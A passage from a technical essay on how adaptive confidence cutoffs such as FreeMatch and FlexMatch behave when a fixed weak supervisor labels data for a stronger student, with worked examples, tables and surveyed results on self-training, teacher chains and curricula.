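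The choice of λ, which hardly affected FreeMatch's error on CIFAR-10, matters more here. With the fixed teacher above, the cutoff comes within 0.01 of its final value after about 30, 340, 3,400 and 34,000 steps for λ = 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and 0.9999. A FreeMatch run is much longer than any of these, at about a million steps, but fine-tuning can take far fewer. Two passes through 10,000 examples in batches of 32 take only 625 steps. With λ = 0.999, the cutoff would reach only 0.64 by the end of that run, so a constant chosen for smoothing would determine how strict the filter gets.

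FreeMatch's class adjustment freezes in the same way. The running average for class c becomes

$$\tilde p_t(c)=\frac{\lambda^t}{C}+(1-\lambda^t)\,\bar q(c)$$

where q̄(c) is the average probability that the supervisor gives to that class. Suppose this is 0.6 for "correct" and 0.4 for "incorrect", with m still at 0.8. The cutoff for "correct" settles at 0.80. For "incorrect" it settles at 0.8 × 0.4/0.6 = 0.53, which excludes very little because the chosen class in a two-class problem always has a probability of at least 0.5. With averages of 0.65 and 0.35 it settles at 0.43, and every "incorrect" label passes.

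This is the same weakness the rules have with rare classes. If "incorrect" is just the less common answer, its labels stay nearly unfiltered no matter how well the student learns to recognize it.

### FlexMatch's warm-up may never end

FlexMatch counts the examples in each class with a confidence above 0.95. A fixed teacher's confidence in an example never changes, so the counts are final after one pass through the data. FlexMatch's shortcut of storing each example's latest confident prediction makes no difference, because the prediction is always the same.

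Suppose the supervisor divides 10,000 examples equally between two classes, and 30% of the labels in each class have a confidence above 0.95. That gives 1,500 confident labels per class and leaves 7,000 examples uncounted. Since 7,000 is larger than 1,500, the warm-up rule uses it as the denominator, and the ratio for each class is 1,500/7,000 = 0.214. The curve x/(2−x) maps this ratio to 0.12, and multiplying by 0.95 gives a cutoff of 0.114 for both classes. A two-class prediction always has a confidence of at least 0.5, so every label passes for the rest of training.

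For two balanced classes, the arithmetic reduces to a short formula in s, the share of labels above 0.95:

$$\mathcal{T}=0.95\cdot\frac{s}{4-5s}\quad\text{if } s<\tfrac23,\qquad \mathcal{T}=0.95\quad\text{otherwise}$$

At s = 60% the permanent cutoff is 0.57, and at 70% it is 0.95. Below about 58%, the cutoff is under 0.5 and excludes nothing. From two thirds upward, it is as strict as FlexMatch allows. Raising the supervisor's share of confident labels by about nine percentage points can therefore move the cutoff from excluding nothing to its strictest setting.

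The warm-up is harder to leave when there are more classes. For C balanced classes, the largest class count matches the number of uncounted examples only when s, the fraction of examples counted, reaches C/(C+1), which is 91% for ten classes and 99% for a hundred. A learner that trains on its own labels can eventually reach that fraction, but a fixed supervisor that starts below it stays below it.

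What makes this worse is that s says little about how good the supervisor is. To see this, multiply the two-Gaussian supervisor's raw scores by a constant, as temperature scaling does, which leaves its accuracy at 84.1%. A label with a confidence of 0.80 in the first row below has one of 0.93 in the second and 0.97 in the third:

| β | Raw scores, relative to the first row | Labels above 0.95 | FlexMatch's permanent cutoff | Labels that pass | Right labels among those |
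|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.91 | ×1 | 30% | 0.114 | 100% | 84.1% |
| 3.54 | ×1.85 | 60% | 0.57 | 96% | 85.4% |
| 4.74 | ×2.48 | 70% | 0.95 | 70% | 92.5% |

FlexMatch doesn't filter the labels from the supervisor in the first row, which is nearly calibrated (it would be exactly calibrated at β = 2). It applies its strictest cutoff to the supervisor in the third row, which is badly overconfident. Someone who corrected that overconfidence with temperature scaling would unintentionally turn the filter off.

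FreeMatch is less sensitive to scale, as the earlier table for this example showed, but it errs in the opposite direction by accepting more of the overconfident supervisor's labels.

FlexMatch's counts start at zero and grow as the student sees the data, so even in the third row the cutoff stays below 0.5 until about 83% of the first pass is over. If the student goes through the data only once, most of its training is unfiltered. This is easy to fix by doing the counting before training starts, since the supervisor's confidences are all available beforehand, but the rule would no longer be adaptive.

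### Any cutoff keeps a top slice of the same labels

This holds well beyond FlexMatch and FreeMatch. Take all the examples that the supervisor assigns to one class and sort them by its confidence. The order never changes, so whatever formula produces the cutoff, the labels that pass are always the top part of the same list. A higher cutoff keeps a shorter part, and a lower one keeps that part plus the next labels down. At step t, the only thing a rule can decide is a number for each class,

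$$k_t(c)=\big|\{\,n:\hat y_n=c,\; c_n>\mathcal{T}_t(c)\,\}\big|$$

the length of the slice. Two rules with the same slice lengths give the student the same training data, even if one has an elaborate theory behind it and the other is a guess.

Once the cutoff settles, the set of labels that pass it is fixed, and one could have found that set before training. This would require the supervisor's mean confidence and its average probability for each class for FreeMatch, and one count per class for FlexMatch. The method in *Trust Functions* selects labels before training. A small network scores every weak label once, using the supervisor's internal activations, and the student then trains on the n labels with the highest scores.

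With two classes, rescaling only moves the cutoff along the list of examples ranked by confidence, but with three or more it can also reorder the list. Suppose the supervisor gives one example the probabilities (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) and another (0.48, 0.26, 0.26), so the first ranks higher. Doubling the raw scores squares the probabilities before they are normalized again, which raises the first confidence to 0.51 and the second to 0.63. Both examples keep their labels, but the second now ranks higher. With three or more classes, the choice of scale can therefore affect which labels are selected as well as how many, but the order is fixed once the scale is chosen.

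A cutoff that keeps moving gives the student different slices at different times. The loss on a batch of B weak labels shows what this can and can't affect:

$$\ell_t=\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}\mathbb{1}\big(c_b>\mathcal{T}_t(\hat y_b)\big)\;\mathrm{H}\big(\hat y_b,\;p_t(y\mid x_b)\big)$$

Here p_t is the student's prediction at step t. The cutoff and the student change during training, but the target ŷ_b, unlike FixMatch's, stays the same. A schedule for a fixed supervisor can therefore change when a label arrives and how often the student trains on it, and a wrong label stays wrong however long the training lasts. (The same is true if the targets are the supervisor's probabilities instead of definite classes.)

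In the third row of the FlexMatch table, about 1,590 of 10,000 labels are wrong. The cutoff of 0.95 removes around 1,060 of them, along with 1,940 correct ones, which could well be worthwhile. The other 530 are the wrong labels in which the supervisor is most confident. A higher cutoff would remove some of them, along with many more correct labels, but no cutoff would correct any of them.

For noisy labels, *Calibrated Disambiguation for Partial Multi-label Learning* (2026) distinguishes re-weighting, which changes how much an example counts, from re-labeling, which replaces a label that is probably wrong. A confidence cutoff is the simplest kind of re-weighting, with a weight of 0 or 1. When the learner is its own teacher, FlexMatch and FreeMatch also re-label examples, because the learner's predictions change as it trains. With a fixed teacher the labels never change, so both methods only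 re-weight.

Some related methods that start with labels from an outside model explicitly re-label examples. *Incremental Pseudo-Labeling for Black-Box Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2024) starts from the predictions of a "black-box" model, which the user can query but not inspect or change. It trains a new network for different data by gradually enlarging the set of high-confidence examples and correcting the pseudo-labels of low-confidence ones. A moving cutoff on frozen confidences could enlarge the set but could not correct the labels.

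However, a student doesn't always reproduce the errors in its labels. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) mathematically analyzes a small nonlinear image network trained on fixed labels from a linear one. When data were abundant, the student learned the underlying pattern early in training despite the errors, but training for too long could then make it worse.

### Could the student's progress time the cutoff?

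Learner-status thresholds still have a good defense when the supervisor is frozen. The student keeps changing, so one could measure its progress and use that to adjust a cutoff on the supervisor's confidence. The cutoff would then follow a learner again, which would remove the pointless averaging in the FreeMatch example.

The obvious version computes FreeMatch's running average from the student's confidence and compares the supervisor's confidence with it, but the two models' confidences are on different scales. In ordinary FreeMatch, the cutoff is an average of the same confidences that have to exceed it, so some will unless they are all equal. An average of the student's confidences doesn't guarantee that any of the supervisor's will exceed it. For the supervisor with a mean confidence of 0.80, about 17% of the labels would pass if the student's average reached 0.95, and under 6% if it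 reached 0.98. If the supervisor's confidence never went above 0.9, no labels would pass at either cutoff. This could happen while the student still had a lot to learn, because a student can become very confident without becoming much more accurate.

The scale problem goes away if the student's progress directly sets the fraction of labels used, say from the top 20% at the start to the top 80% at the end. This is a curriculum, a training plan that orders examples, usually from easy to hard. It improves on a cutoff that moves for no reason, but the size of the gain depends on how much a curriculum helps.

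Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020) trained over 25,000 models for *When Do Curricula Work?*, the largest test of this. Their set-up closely matches a moving cutoff on frozen confidences. A scoring function gives every example a difficulty before training starts, and a pacing function sets how many examples the model may use at each step. They tried 180 pacing functions on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, adding examples easiest first, hardest first or in random order.

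In standard training, none of the orders Wu and colleagues tested gave a statistically significant improvement. Random order did as well as easiest first, so any benefit seemed to come from the growing size of the training set. This counts against timing by the student's progress, which can at most pick a better pacing function. If none of 180 pacing functions helps much, one chosen that way probably won't either. However, all 180 were preset, and Wu and colleagues point out that their framework can't represent a curriculum that responds to training.

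Two of their other results are more favourable to the objection. Training on the easiest examples first helped when they cut training on CIFAR-100 from 35,200 steps to 1,760 or 352, and when they added noise to the labels. Weak-to-strong fine-tuning can also be short, and weak labels are noisy, so I expect some of the benefit to carry over, but less than their results suggest. Their models learned from scratch, whereas a strong student already has most of the relevant knowledge. A supervisor's errors are also likely to follow patterns that the student can learn, and ordering examples by the supervisor's confidence puts its most confident errors early in training.

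The supervisor's confidence also may not rank examples by how easy they are for the student. Wu and colleagues found that networks with similar architectures learn images in a similar order, but the agreement was much weaker between convolutional and fully connected networks. A small language model and a large one of the same family might agree fairly well. Even so, many of the examples that are hard for the small model may be trivial for the large one, and an easiest-first order would hold those back.

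Evidence from weak-to-strong training itself points the same way. The filter in *Trust Functions* tends to select easier chess puzzles, so its designers checked whether the easiness alone would help. They drew random puzzles with the same mix of difficulty as the filtered set, which left the labels about as noisy as in an ordinary random sample:

| Student size (parameters) | Accuracy, ordinary random sample | Accuracy, random sample with the easier mix |
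|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 22.1% | 24.8% |
| 4 billion | 27.0% | 29.7% |
| 8 billion | 33.7% | 32.7% |
| 14 billion | 38.1% | 35.9% |

The easier mix helped the two smaller students and slightly hurt the two larger ones. This comparison varied which examples the students saw, not their order, so it is only indirect evidence about curricula. The result for the larger students still matters because they are the kind of student that weak-to-strong training is about.

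Theoretical results are also mixed. *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks* (2021) analyzes a simplified model of learning in which the "teacher" is a network that generates the true labels, so it is never wrong. In one of its settings, ordering the examples helps only when the standard training procedure is changed.

When the supervisor's confidences are frozen, the rising cutoffs in FlexMatch and FreeMatch start with all the labels and narrow to the most confident ones, rather than going from easy to hard. Wu and colleagues' pacing functions only add examples, so their results don't cover this case. The analysis by Oh and colleagues gives a reason why it might work. If a student learns the general pattern first and the supervisor's errors later, a cutoff that rises at the right moment would remove many of the errors before the student fits them. The student's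 progress could help find that moment, and a preset schedule could easily miss it. This is my extrapolation from their result, and stopping the training early might achieve much the same. A rising cutoff also wouldn't fix the supervisor's most confident errors, which would stay in the data longest.

The labels can improve only if the student affects the targets as well as the timing. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) trains a model to predict whether the strong student can answer a given question correctly. If the model predicts that it can, the student trains on its own answer, and otherwise on a smoothed version of the weak label. This can replace a supervisor's confident mistake with a different label. The method needs true answers to a set of questions, so that the predictive model can learn when the student is right.

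## What counts as a teacher that improves with the student

In many training schemes, the teacher is a separate model from the student but still changes during training. A learner-status threshold works as designed with such a teacher only if the student's learning changes the teacher's labels and those changes make the labels more accurate. Some teachers meet only one of these conditions.

### Teachers that change at every step

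The smallest departure from self-labeling is a teacher built from the student's own recent weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Tarvainen and Valpola (2017), in *Mean teachers are better role models*, update the teacher's weights θ′ after every step by moving them slightly toward the student's weights θ:

$$\theta'_t=\alpha\,\theta'_{t-1}+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_t$$

With α = 0.999, the weights in this average have a mean age of about 1,000 steps. Tarvainen and Valpola used α = 0.99 early in training, which reduces the mean age to about 100 steps, because the student improves quickly then and old weights should lose their influence on the teacher sooner.

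After an initial period, the averaged model was more accurate than the student it came from. Tarvainen and Valpola describe a "virtuous feedback cycle" in which each improves the other. With 250 labels on SVHN, the error was 4.35% with the averaged teacher, compared with 9.69% when the student learned from its own current predictions. With all 73,257 labels, both versions had an error of 2.50%. These results show that better labels help when true ones are scarce, but they don't compare a changing teacher with a frozen one, since the teacher changes in both versions.

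Mean Teacher comes close to meeting all four premises behind learner-status thresholds. The one it meets least well is that confidence rises. The loss on unlabeled images is the squared difference between the student's probabilities and the teacher's, so it is zero whenever the two match, however confident they are. The labeled images therefore have to supply most of the push toward confident predictions. The unlabeled loss also removes one way for confidence to grow without learning.

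Mean Teacher has no confidence cutoff, but one could add FreeMatch's. With λ = 0.999, the cutoff would trail the teacher by about 1,000 steps, and the teacher already trails the student by about 1,000. These lags hardly matter in a run of a million steps, but in a fine-tuning run of 625 steps, the starting weights would still make up 54% of the teacher's weights at the end.

Pham, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Meta Pseudo Labels*, train a separate teacher on the student's results. They criticize the usual practice of keeping a pretrained teacher fixed, which they say leads to confirmation bias when its pseudo-labels are inaccurate. (They use the term broadly, since the errors here are the teacher's and the student inherits them.) Their method alternates between two updates:

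$$w'=w-a\,\frac{\partial U(v,w)}{\partial w},\qquad v'=v-b\,\frac{\partial L(w')}{\partial v}$$

Here w and v are the weights of the student and the teacher, the fractions are the slopes of the losses, and a and b set the size of each step. U is the student's loss on the teacher's pseudo-labels, and L is its loss on images with true labels. The student takes a step on the pseudo-labels, and the teacher then changes so that such a step would lower L. A pseudo-label becomes more probable if training the student on it also lowers L.

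Pham and colleagues illustrate this with their own version of the two-moons problem, which has 2,000 points and only six labels. A fixed teacher trained on the six labels drew a bad boundary, and in a typical run its student misclassified half the data. With feedback, the student found the right boundary much more often, although the paper gives no success rate. On ImageNet with 10% of the labels, their student reached 73.89% accuracy, compared with 68.07% for UDA, an earlier semi-supervised method. However, they also used UDA to help train the teacher and fine-tuned the student on labeled images afterwards, so the feedback may not explain the whole gain.

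This teacher improves with the student, but its confidence plays no part in the improvement. It could become less confident about an image if that helped the student. The evidence of progress comes from true labels, which weak-to-strong training assumes are unavailable for the task. Replacing them with weak labels wouldn't work, because the feedback would then reward the teacher for making the student agree with the weak supervisor even when the supervisor is wrong.

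*Self Meta Pseudo Labels* (2022) drops the separate teacher to save memory. A single model trains on its own confident predictions, then makes a second update based on how the first one affected its performance on labeled examples. The second update checks whether the model's own labels help, but this check again needs true labels.

### Teachers replaced between rounds

Other methods let the student finish training before it becomes the teacher. *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (Xie, Luong and colleagues, 2019) trained a network on ImageNet's labels and used it to label a large collection of other images. A larger network then trained on both sets and became the next teacher, and the process repeated. Three successive students reached 87.6%, 88.1% and 88.4% accuracy on ImageNet.

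The larger network reached 85.5% with labeled images alone. The first round, with one frozen teacher, produced 2.1 points of the total 2.9-point gain, and replacing the teacher twice added the other 0.8. That 0.8 may overstate the benefit of a better teacher, because the third round also doubled the ratio of unlabeled to labeled images in each batch.

A student can outperform a frozen teacher of the same kind only if it doesn't copy the teacher perfectly. According to the survey *Self-Training* (2022), labeling all the unlabeled data at once would give a classifier that performs identically to the initial one, so each round should use only a selected portion. The performance would be identical if the student copied its teacher perfectly. Xie and colleagues prevented this by distorting the student's images and randomly disabling parts of its network, while the teacher labeled clean images.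 In a test with 1.3 million unlabeled images and a teacher at 83.3% accuracy, the student reached 83.9% with this noise and 83.2% without it. In weak-to-strong training, the student's pretraining can have a similar effect.

Noisy Student has a teacher that improves, but its confidence cutoff of 0.3 doesn't depend on the teacher or the student. The confidences came from a separate small network, EfficientNet-B0, which never changed. The cutoff was mainly meant to remove images unlike anything in ImageNet.

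Xie and colleagues also argue against using a model as a teacher while it is still training, because early on it is inaccurate and spreads its probabilities widely. They describe confidence filtering as one of the common workarounds. If they are right, learner-status thresholds partly solve a problem that a fully trained teacher doesn't have. The fixed supervisor in weak-to-strong training is fully trained, even though it is weak.

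Curriculum labeling, proposed by Cascante-Bonilla and colleagues, ties the confidence cutoff to the training round. As *ASPER* (2023) summarizes it, the method retrains a model in each round on its most confident pseudo-labels. The implementation in *Revisiting Self-Training with Regularized Pseudo-Labeling for Tabular Data* (2023) starts with the top 20% and adds 20 percentage points per round. It also resets the classifiers' weights after each labeling, so only the pseudo-labels pass from one model to the next. This limits the build-up of confirmation bias, though wrong labels can still carry over.

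*ASPER* applies the same idea to extracting facts from text, with a cutoff that falls to zero over the rounds, whereas FreeMatch's cutoff rises. Both rules assume that the model improves, so this assumption alone doesn't determine which way the cutoff should move. One possible reason for the difference is that FreeMatch's learner can replace a bad label the next time it processes the image, while a round-based method keeps a bad label for the whole round, so it needs to be stricter at the start.

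The table shows how the premises fare for each kind of teacher:

| Teacher | Does the learner write the labels? | Does the teacher's confidence rise? | Does accuracy rise with it? | When can labels change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The learner itself (FixMatch) | Yes | Yes, the loss rewards it | Often | Every step |
| Average of the learner's weights (Mean Teacher) | Nearly | Probably, with a delay | Often | Every step |
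| Network trained on the student's results (Meta Pseudo Labels) | No | Not necessarily | Accuracy may rise without it | Every step |
| Previous round's student (Noisy Student, curriculum labeling) | Its predecessor does | Only between rounds | Only between rounds, if at all | Between rounds |
| Fixed supervisor | No | No | No | Never |

### Why a cutoff should change only between rounds

Within a round, the teacher is the previous student and does not change, so moving the cutoff only selects more or fewer pseudo-labels from the same ranked list. The cutoff can reflect a better teacher only after that teacher has relabeled the data. Three rounds therefore allow three meaningful cutoff settings, however many training steps each round contains.

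FreeMatch and FlexMatch would handle the change of teacher badly if they simply kept running. Suppose the old teacher's mean confidence is 0.80 and the new one's is 0.90. FreeMatch's running average with λ = 0.999 needs about 2,300 steps to come within 0.01 of the new mean. After a round of 625 steps it has reached only 0.85, so the rule uses a mixture of the two teachers' confidences throughout the round.

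FlexMatch has a different problem. It replaces an example's stored class only when the new prediction is confident, so the old teacher's class stays in the count if the new teacher is unsure. Computing the cutoff from scratch on the new labels before each round fixes both problems. The new teacher may also be more or less overconfident than the old one, so a confidence of 0.95 can correspond to different accuracy in different rounds. Keeping a fixed percentage of the labels partly avoids this problem.

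Some methods lie between stepwise and continuous updating. *Censer* (2022), a method for speech recognition, stores its pseudo-labels in a pool. A setting controls how often new ones replace them and can also keep training from diverging. *Censer* also divides training into K stages, and in stage k it uses the best-scoring k/K of the unlabeled samples. Later stages last longer because they use more data. With five stages, the first takes a fifteenth of the run and the last takes a third. The cutoff follows a preset plan, even though the labels change with the model.

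### Chains from weak to strong

Burns and colleagues tested bootstrapping, a round-based version of weak-to-strong training in which the weak supervisor labels data for a slightly larger model, which then labels data for a larger one, and so on. On chess puzzles, where the model predicts the best move, they used two intermediate models before the final student. This improved PGR, especially for the largest students. Accuracy kept rising with student size, whereas it levelled off when the weak supervisor taught the large models directly.

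In preliminary experiments, bootstrapping helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all on predicting which chatbot answer people prefer. Burns and colleagues find this intuitive because PGR on these tasks was roughly constant or rose as the gap between supervisor and student grew. On chess, PGR fell as the gap grew, so several small steps should beat one large step.

A constant PGR doesn't quite explain the result, though. Suppose a supervisor has 60% accuracy, the next three models have ceilings of 70%, 80% and 90%, and each step recovers half the gap. The largest model reaches 75% when the supervisor teaches it directly. Through the chain, the three students reach 65%, 72.5% and 81.25%, so chaining should help even when PGR is constant. It loses its advantage if small steps recover less of the gap. At 30% per step, for example, the last student reaches only 74.7%.

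It could also fail if an intermediate student is a worse teacher than its accuracy suggests. Burns and colleagues found that smaller students agreed with their supervisor's errors more often than larger ones did. An intermediate model may therefore learn errors that the largest student would not have learned, and then pass them on in its labels.

In either case, the final student never labels anything. The teachers improve from step to step partly because each is a larger model, not because the final student is learning. A cutoff based on the final student's progress would therefore filter labels that the student's progress can't change.

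*Trust Functions* adds filtering to such a chain, again on chess puzzles. The chain starts with a 0.6-billion-parameter model that solves 6.9% of the puzzles, and each trained student becomes the next teacher. The scoring network, here trained on labeled puzzles, picks 50,000 labels for each student. The table gives the percentage of test puzzles that each student solved, by its number of parameters:

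| Training | 4 billion | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest teacher, unfiltered | 27.0 | 33.7 | 38.1 |
| Chain, unfiltered | 30.1 | 34.2 | 39.1 |
| Smallest teacher, filtered | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.1 |
| 8-billion teacher in one step, filtered | – | – | 46.1 |
| Chain, filtered | 36.9 | 40.1 | 48.2 |
| True labels | 36.2 | 37.0 | 40.0 |

For the largest student, chaining adds 1.0 point without filtering and 4.1 points with it. About half of the 4.1 points comes from having a larger final teacher, since the 8-billion-parameter model reaches 46.1% in a single step. Filtering without a chain adds 6.0 points. An improving teacher helps here, but filtering the labels helps more, and using both gives the best result.

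The filtered chain beats training on true labels mainly because it also selects which puzzles the student sees. When the researchers kept the puzzles selected in the one-step version but replaced their labels with true ones, the largest student still reached 43.6%. The chain results come from a single domain with plenty of labeled puzzles for training the filter. These results are good evidence that a chain can improve when something other than the teacher's own confidence selects the labels, but they don't show that it would improve with a confidence cutoff.

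### A teacher that changes without improving

The interpretability team at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried a chain in which the student model stays the same size. A half-billion-parameter model first supervised an eight-billion-parameter one. The trained student then relabeled its own training data, and a fresh copy of the original large model trained on the new labels. The team hoped this would limit how much the student learned its supervisor's errors. A fresh copy that imitated the new labels perfectly would still do no worse than the first student.

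Two rounds of relabeling didn't consistently improve performance across 21 language datasets. The researchers suggest that ordinary weak-to-strong training may already be close to eliciting everything the large model knows about these tasks. Their usual loss also included a term that pulls the student toward its own predictions, so relabeling may have had less to add.

The student in this experiment does change its teacher, because the labels come from an earlier copy of the same model. Each round could correct mistakes from the last, but the teacher does not improve. EleutherAI's team notes that after many rounds the student might converge to "whatever function is most salient to it", even if that function is unrelated to the task.

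A learner-status threshold could easily mistake such a change for progress. To see how, take the two-Gaussian classifier as the first teacher, with means 2 apart, standard deviations of 1 and β = 2. Suppose a retrained student replaces it, and one computes FreeMatch's cutoff afresh from the new labels. In the table, the better replacement has found features that move the means 4 apart. The other two have β = 5 instead, and the last one's boundary has also shifted by 0.5 toward the positive class:

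| Teacher | Accuracy on all examples | FreeMatch's overall cutoff | Labels that pass | Right labels among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First teacher | 84.1% | 0.84 | 60% | 94.4% |
| Better replacement | 97.7% | 0.94 | 74% | over 99.9% |
| Same answers, more confident | 84.1% | 0.93 | 75% | 91.5% |
| Worse answers, more confident | 81.2% | 0.93 | 86% | 87.7% |

All three replacement teachers raise FreeMatch's cutoff by about the same amount. The worst teacher has the most labels accepted because it predicts "positive" less often, which leads FreeMatch to lower the cutoff for that class to 0.57. FlexMatch is no better at distinguishing the teachers. Its cutoff is 0.13 for the first teacher, which excludes no labels, and 0.95 for both the better replacement and the one that is only more confident.

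True labels could reveal the difference, but detecting a small decline takes many of them. The better replacement's gain of 13.6 points would be clear with 100 labeled examples. If both teachers were tested on the same examples, it would take about 570 for the worst replacement's loss of 2.9 points to reach two standard errors.

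## Which threshold lessons still hold for a fixed supervisor's confidence

Work on self-labeling offers four lessons about confidence cutoffs: a stricter cutoff gives fewer but cleaner labels, classes need separate cutoffs, calibration matters, and the cutoff should follow the learner's progress. The first three are about a set of labels and their confidences, so they can hold for a supervisor that never changes, and a practitioner can apply each once, before training the student. The fourth depends on the labeler improving during training, so it doesn't hold for a fixed supervisor.

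### Stricter cutoffs give cleaner labels but not always a better student

If a supervisor's confidence tracks its accuracy at all, a higher cutoff leaves a smaller share of wrong labels, but the student may not learn more from the labels that remain. Burns and colleagues trained students on only the 5% to 20% of weak labels in each class with the highest supervisor confidence. This helped when the weak labels were only about 60% accurate, but not once accuracy reached around 70% to 80%. They saw this pattern on language tasks and chess puzzles, although the experiments were preliminary and they didn't fully tune the method.

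Bad calibration is an unlikely explanation, since the weak labels were typically well-calibrated. It is also unlikely that the filter failed to clean the labels. To see what it should do, take a calibrated version of the two-Gaussian supervisor, adjust the distance between the class means to get three levels of accuracy, and keep the most confident 10% of labels:

| Accuracy of all labels | Accuracy of the top 10% | Value of each label, relative to no filter |
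|---|---|---|
| 60% | 74% | 6.0 times |
| 70% | 91% | 4.3 times |
| 80% | 98.5% | 2.6 times |

The gain in accuracy is larger for the better supervisors, the opposite of what one would expect from the experiments. The last column fits the experiments better. It uses a standard approximation in which each yes-or-no label is worth about (1−2α)² correct ones if a random fraction α of the labels is wrong. At 60% accuracy, a label is worth only 0.04 of a correct one because the right and wrong labels nearly cancel out, so filtering can help a lot. At 80%, a label is already worth 0.36 of a correct one, so even a perfect filter would less than triple its value.

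The filter loses in all three rows by this measure because it discards nine labels out of ten, but it loses least at 60%. That small loss could become a gain in weak-to-strong training, because a supervisor's errors aren't random, so they don't average out as the number of labels grows, and a pretrained student may not need many labels.

With a good teacher, there is even less to gain from filtering. In *StreamHear*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a speech recognizer that has to transcribe while a person is still talking. Its teacher was a fixed model that hears the whole recording and gets about 8% to 10% of the words wrong on the unlabeled audio. They sorted the teacher's transcripts by confidence and trained the student on different shares of them, along with some human transcripts. The table gives the student's word error rate on two collections of company earnings calls, averaged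 over five runs:

| Teacher transcripts kept | Earnings-21 | Earnings-22 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.19% | 12.46% |
| Top 25% | 6.92% | 11.99% |
| Top 50% | 6.83% | 11.86% |
| Top 75% | 6.72% | 11.80% |
| All | 6.63% | 11.76% |

Discarding low-confidence transcripts never helped. The most confident quarter produced half to two thirds of the total improvement, so the rest contributed less per hour of audio but were still useful. Keeping everything suits speech better than yes-or-no labelling, because a transcript with one wrong word still has many correct ones.

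The best evidence for a strict cutoff comes from preference data, where each label marks which of two chatbot answers is better. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) trained small models on part of the human-labeled dataset HH-RLHF and had them label the rest. They then trained larger models on different shares of the most confident labels. Training on the top 30% beat training on all of the small models' labels, and even on the human labels. They measured how often a separate scoring model rated the trained model's answer above the one it gave before preference training.

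This may not contradict Burns and colleagues, because preference labels on HH-RLHF are hard to predict. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a range of students on weak labels for the same collection, and the students agreed with the human choices only 66% to 71% of the time. The 125-million-parameter annotator, the smaller of the two that Afzali and colleagues used, is probably no more accurate, which would put its labels near the range where filtering helped Burns and colleagues. Many low-confidence pairs may also be near-ties with no clearly better answer, so dropping them would lose little. The results are averages over two pairs of models with a single run each, so I would trust the direction of the effect more than its size.

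Confident labels did less well in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an Anthropic study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues that compared Claude agents with human researchers. The humans tuned four earlier methods on chat preferences, including training on confident weak labels. The best of the four had a PGR of 0.23, so training on confident labels recovered at most 23% of the performance gap.

### What the discarded examples could have taught

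The examples a weak supervisor labels confidently are often easy ones, so a strict cutoff can change which examples the student trains on as well as how many of the labels are right. Burns and colleagues separated these effects by training models on easy examples with true labels.

For chess, they measured difficulty by the puzzles' ratings, which are based on how well human players do on them. They trained models on puzzles rated below a cutoff, which they varied from 800 to 1300, and tested them on all puzzles and on hard ones rated 2000 or more. Training on easy puzzles raised average accuracy, and the improvement often extended to puzzles rated 1500 or higher. On the hard puzzles, though, the trained models did about the same as before training or slightly worse.

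Language datasets don't come with difficulty ratings, so the team defined an example's difficulty as the size of the smallest model that got it right along with every larger model. They kept the number of training examples the same at each difficulty cutoff. Allowing harder examples generally increased test accuracy, although small models got worse once the examples were too hard for them. Large models often did well even when trained only on easy examples, which is encouraging for a strong student whose supervisor is confident only about easy questions.

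A third test gave a more optimistic result. GPT-4 labeled the easier question in each of many pairs, and the models then trained on the easiest 30% or 50% of questions. They generalized very well to the rest, but Burns and colleagues warn that noise in GPT-4's ratings may have inflated this result. The ratings agreed fairly well with a weak model's confidence on mathematics problems, but not on some language tasks. So a confidence cutoff doesn't always select easy questions, and not every filter causes the harm seen in these experiments.

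*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) gives a condition under which a student can handle the examples that the cutoff removed. The condition is based on neighbouring examples, such as paraphrases of the same text. Suppose a student gives the same answer to a review and to its paraphrases. If it gets an unlabeled review wrong, it also gets the paraphrases wrong, and some of those may have correct weak labels. A student that fits the weak labels well must therefore be right about most of the unlabeled reviews too.

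The strength of this effect depends on a number c, called the expansion. Roughly, if the student is wrong on some share of the unlabeled examples in a class, the neighbours of those examples have to make up at least c times that share of the labeled ones. (The condition applies to correctly and incorrectly labeled neighbours separately.) In the simplest case, where the student always treats neighbours alike and the condition covers mistakes of any size, the bound for a class is

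$$\text{error on unlabeled examples}\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon-c\,\alpha}{c\,(1-2\alpha)}$$

where α is the share of weak labels that are wrong and ε is the share that the student disagrees with. With α = 10% and ε = 12%, the bound is 2.5% for c = 1, 17.5% for c = 0.5 and 47.5% for c = 0.25. The same labels can therefore tell the student a lot about the discarded examples or almost nothing, depending on how closely the two groups are connected.

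Lang and colleagues checked this on film reviews with a deliberately crude supervisor. It labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse is true, and otherwise gives no label. The student was a simple classifier on top of a pretrained model's sentence representations. These are its worst results from five runs:

| True class | Wrong supervisor labels | Student's error where the supervisor gave a label | Student's error where it gave none |
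|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 4% | 16% |
| Positive | 33% | 35% | 29% |

The student did much better than chance on unlabeled reviews in both classes. It corrected the supervisor's mistakes only on negative reviews, where fewer of the labels were wrong and the measured expansion was higher.

Using a cutoff to discard uncertain labels does little harm if the student generalizes well to unlabeled examples, but it also helps little if the student corrects wrong labels by itself. A strong student may do both, which would explain why filtering often makes so little difference.

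The film-review supervisor may be better for the student than a confidence cutoff, because a review that contains neither word is not necessarily hard. A cutoff that removes nearly all the hard puzzles leaves those puzzles with few neighbours in the training set. That would mean a low value of c, which fits the chess result.

### Classes still need separate cutoffs, for a different reason

In self-labeling, a lower cutoff for some classes gives the learner a chance to catch up on them. A fixed supervisor doesn't improve, but using the same cutoff for every class can still leave the student with a badly skewed training set.

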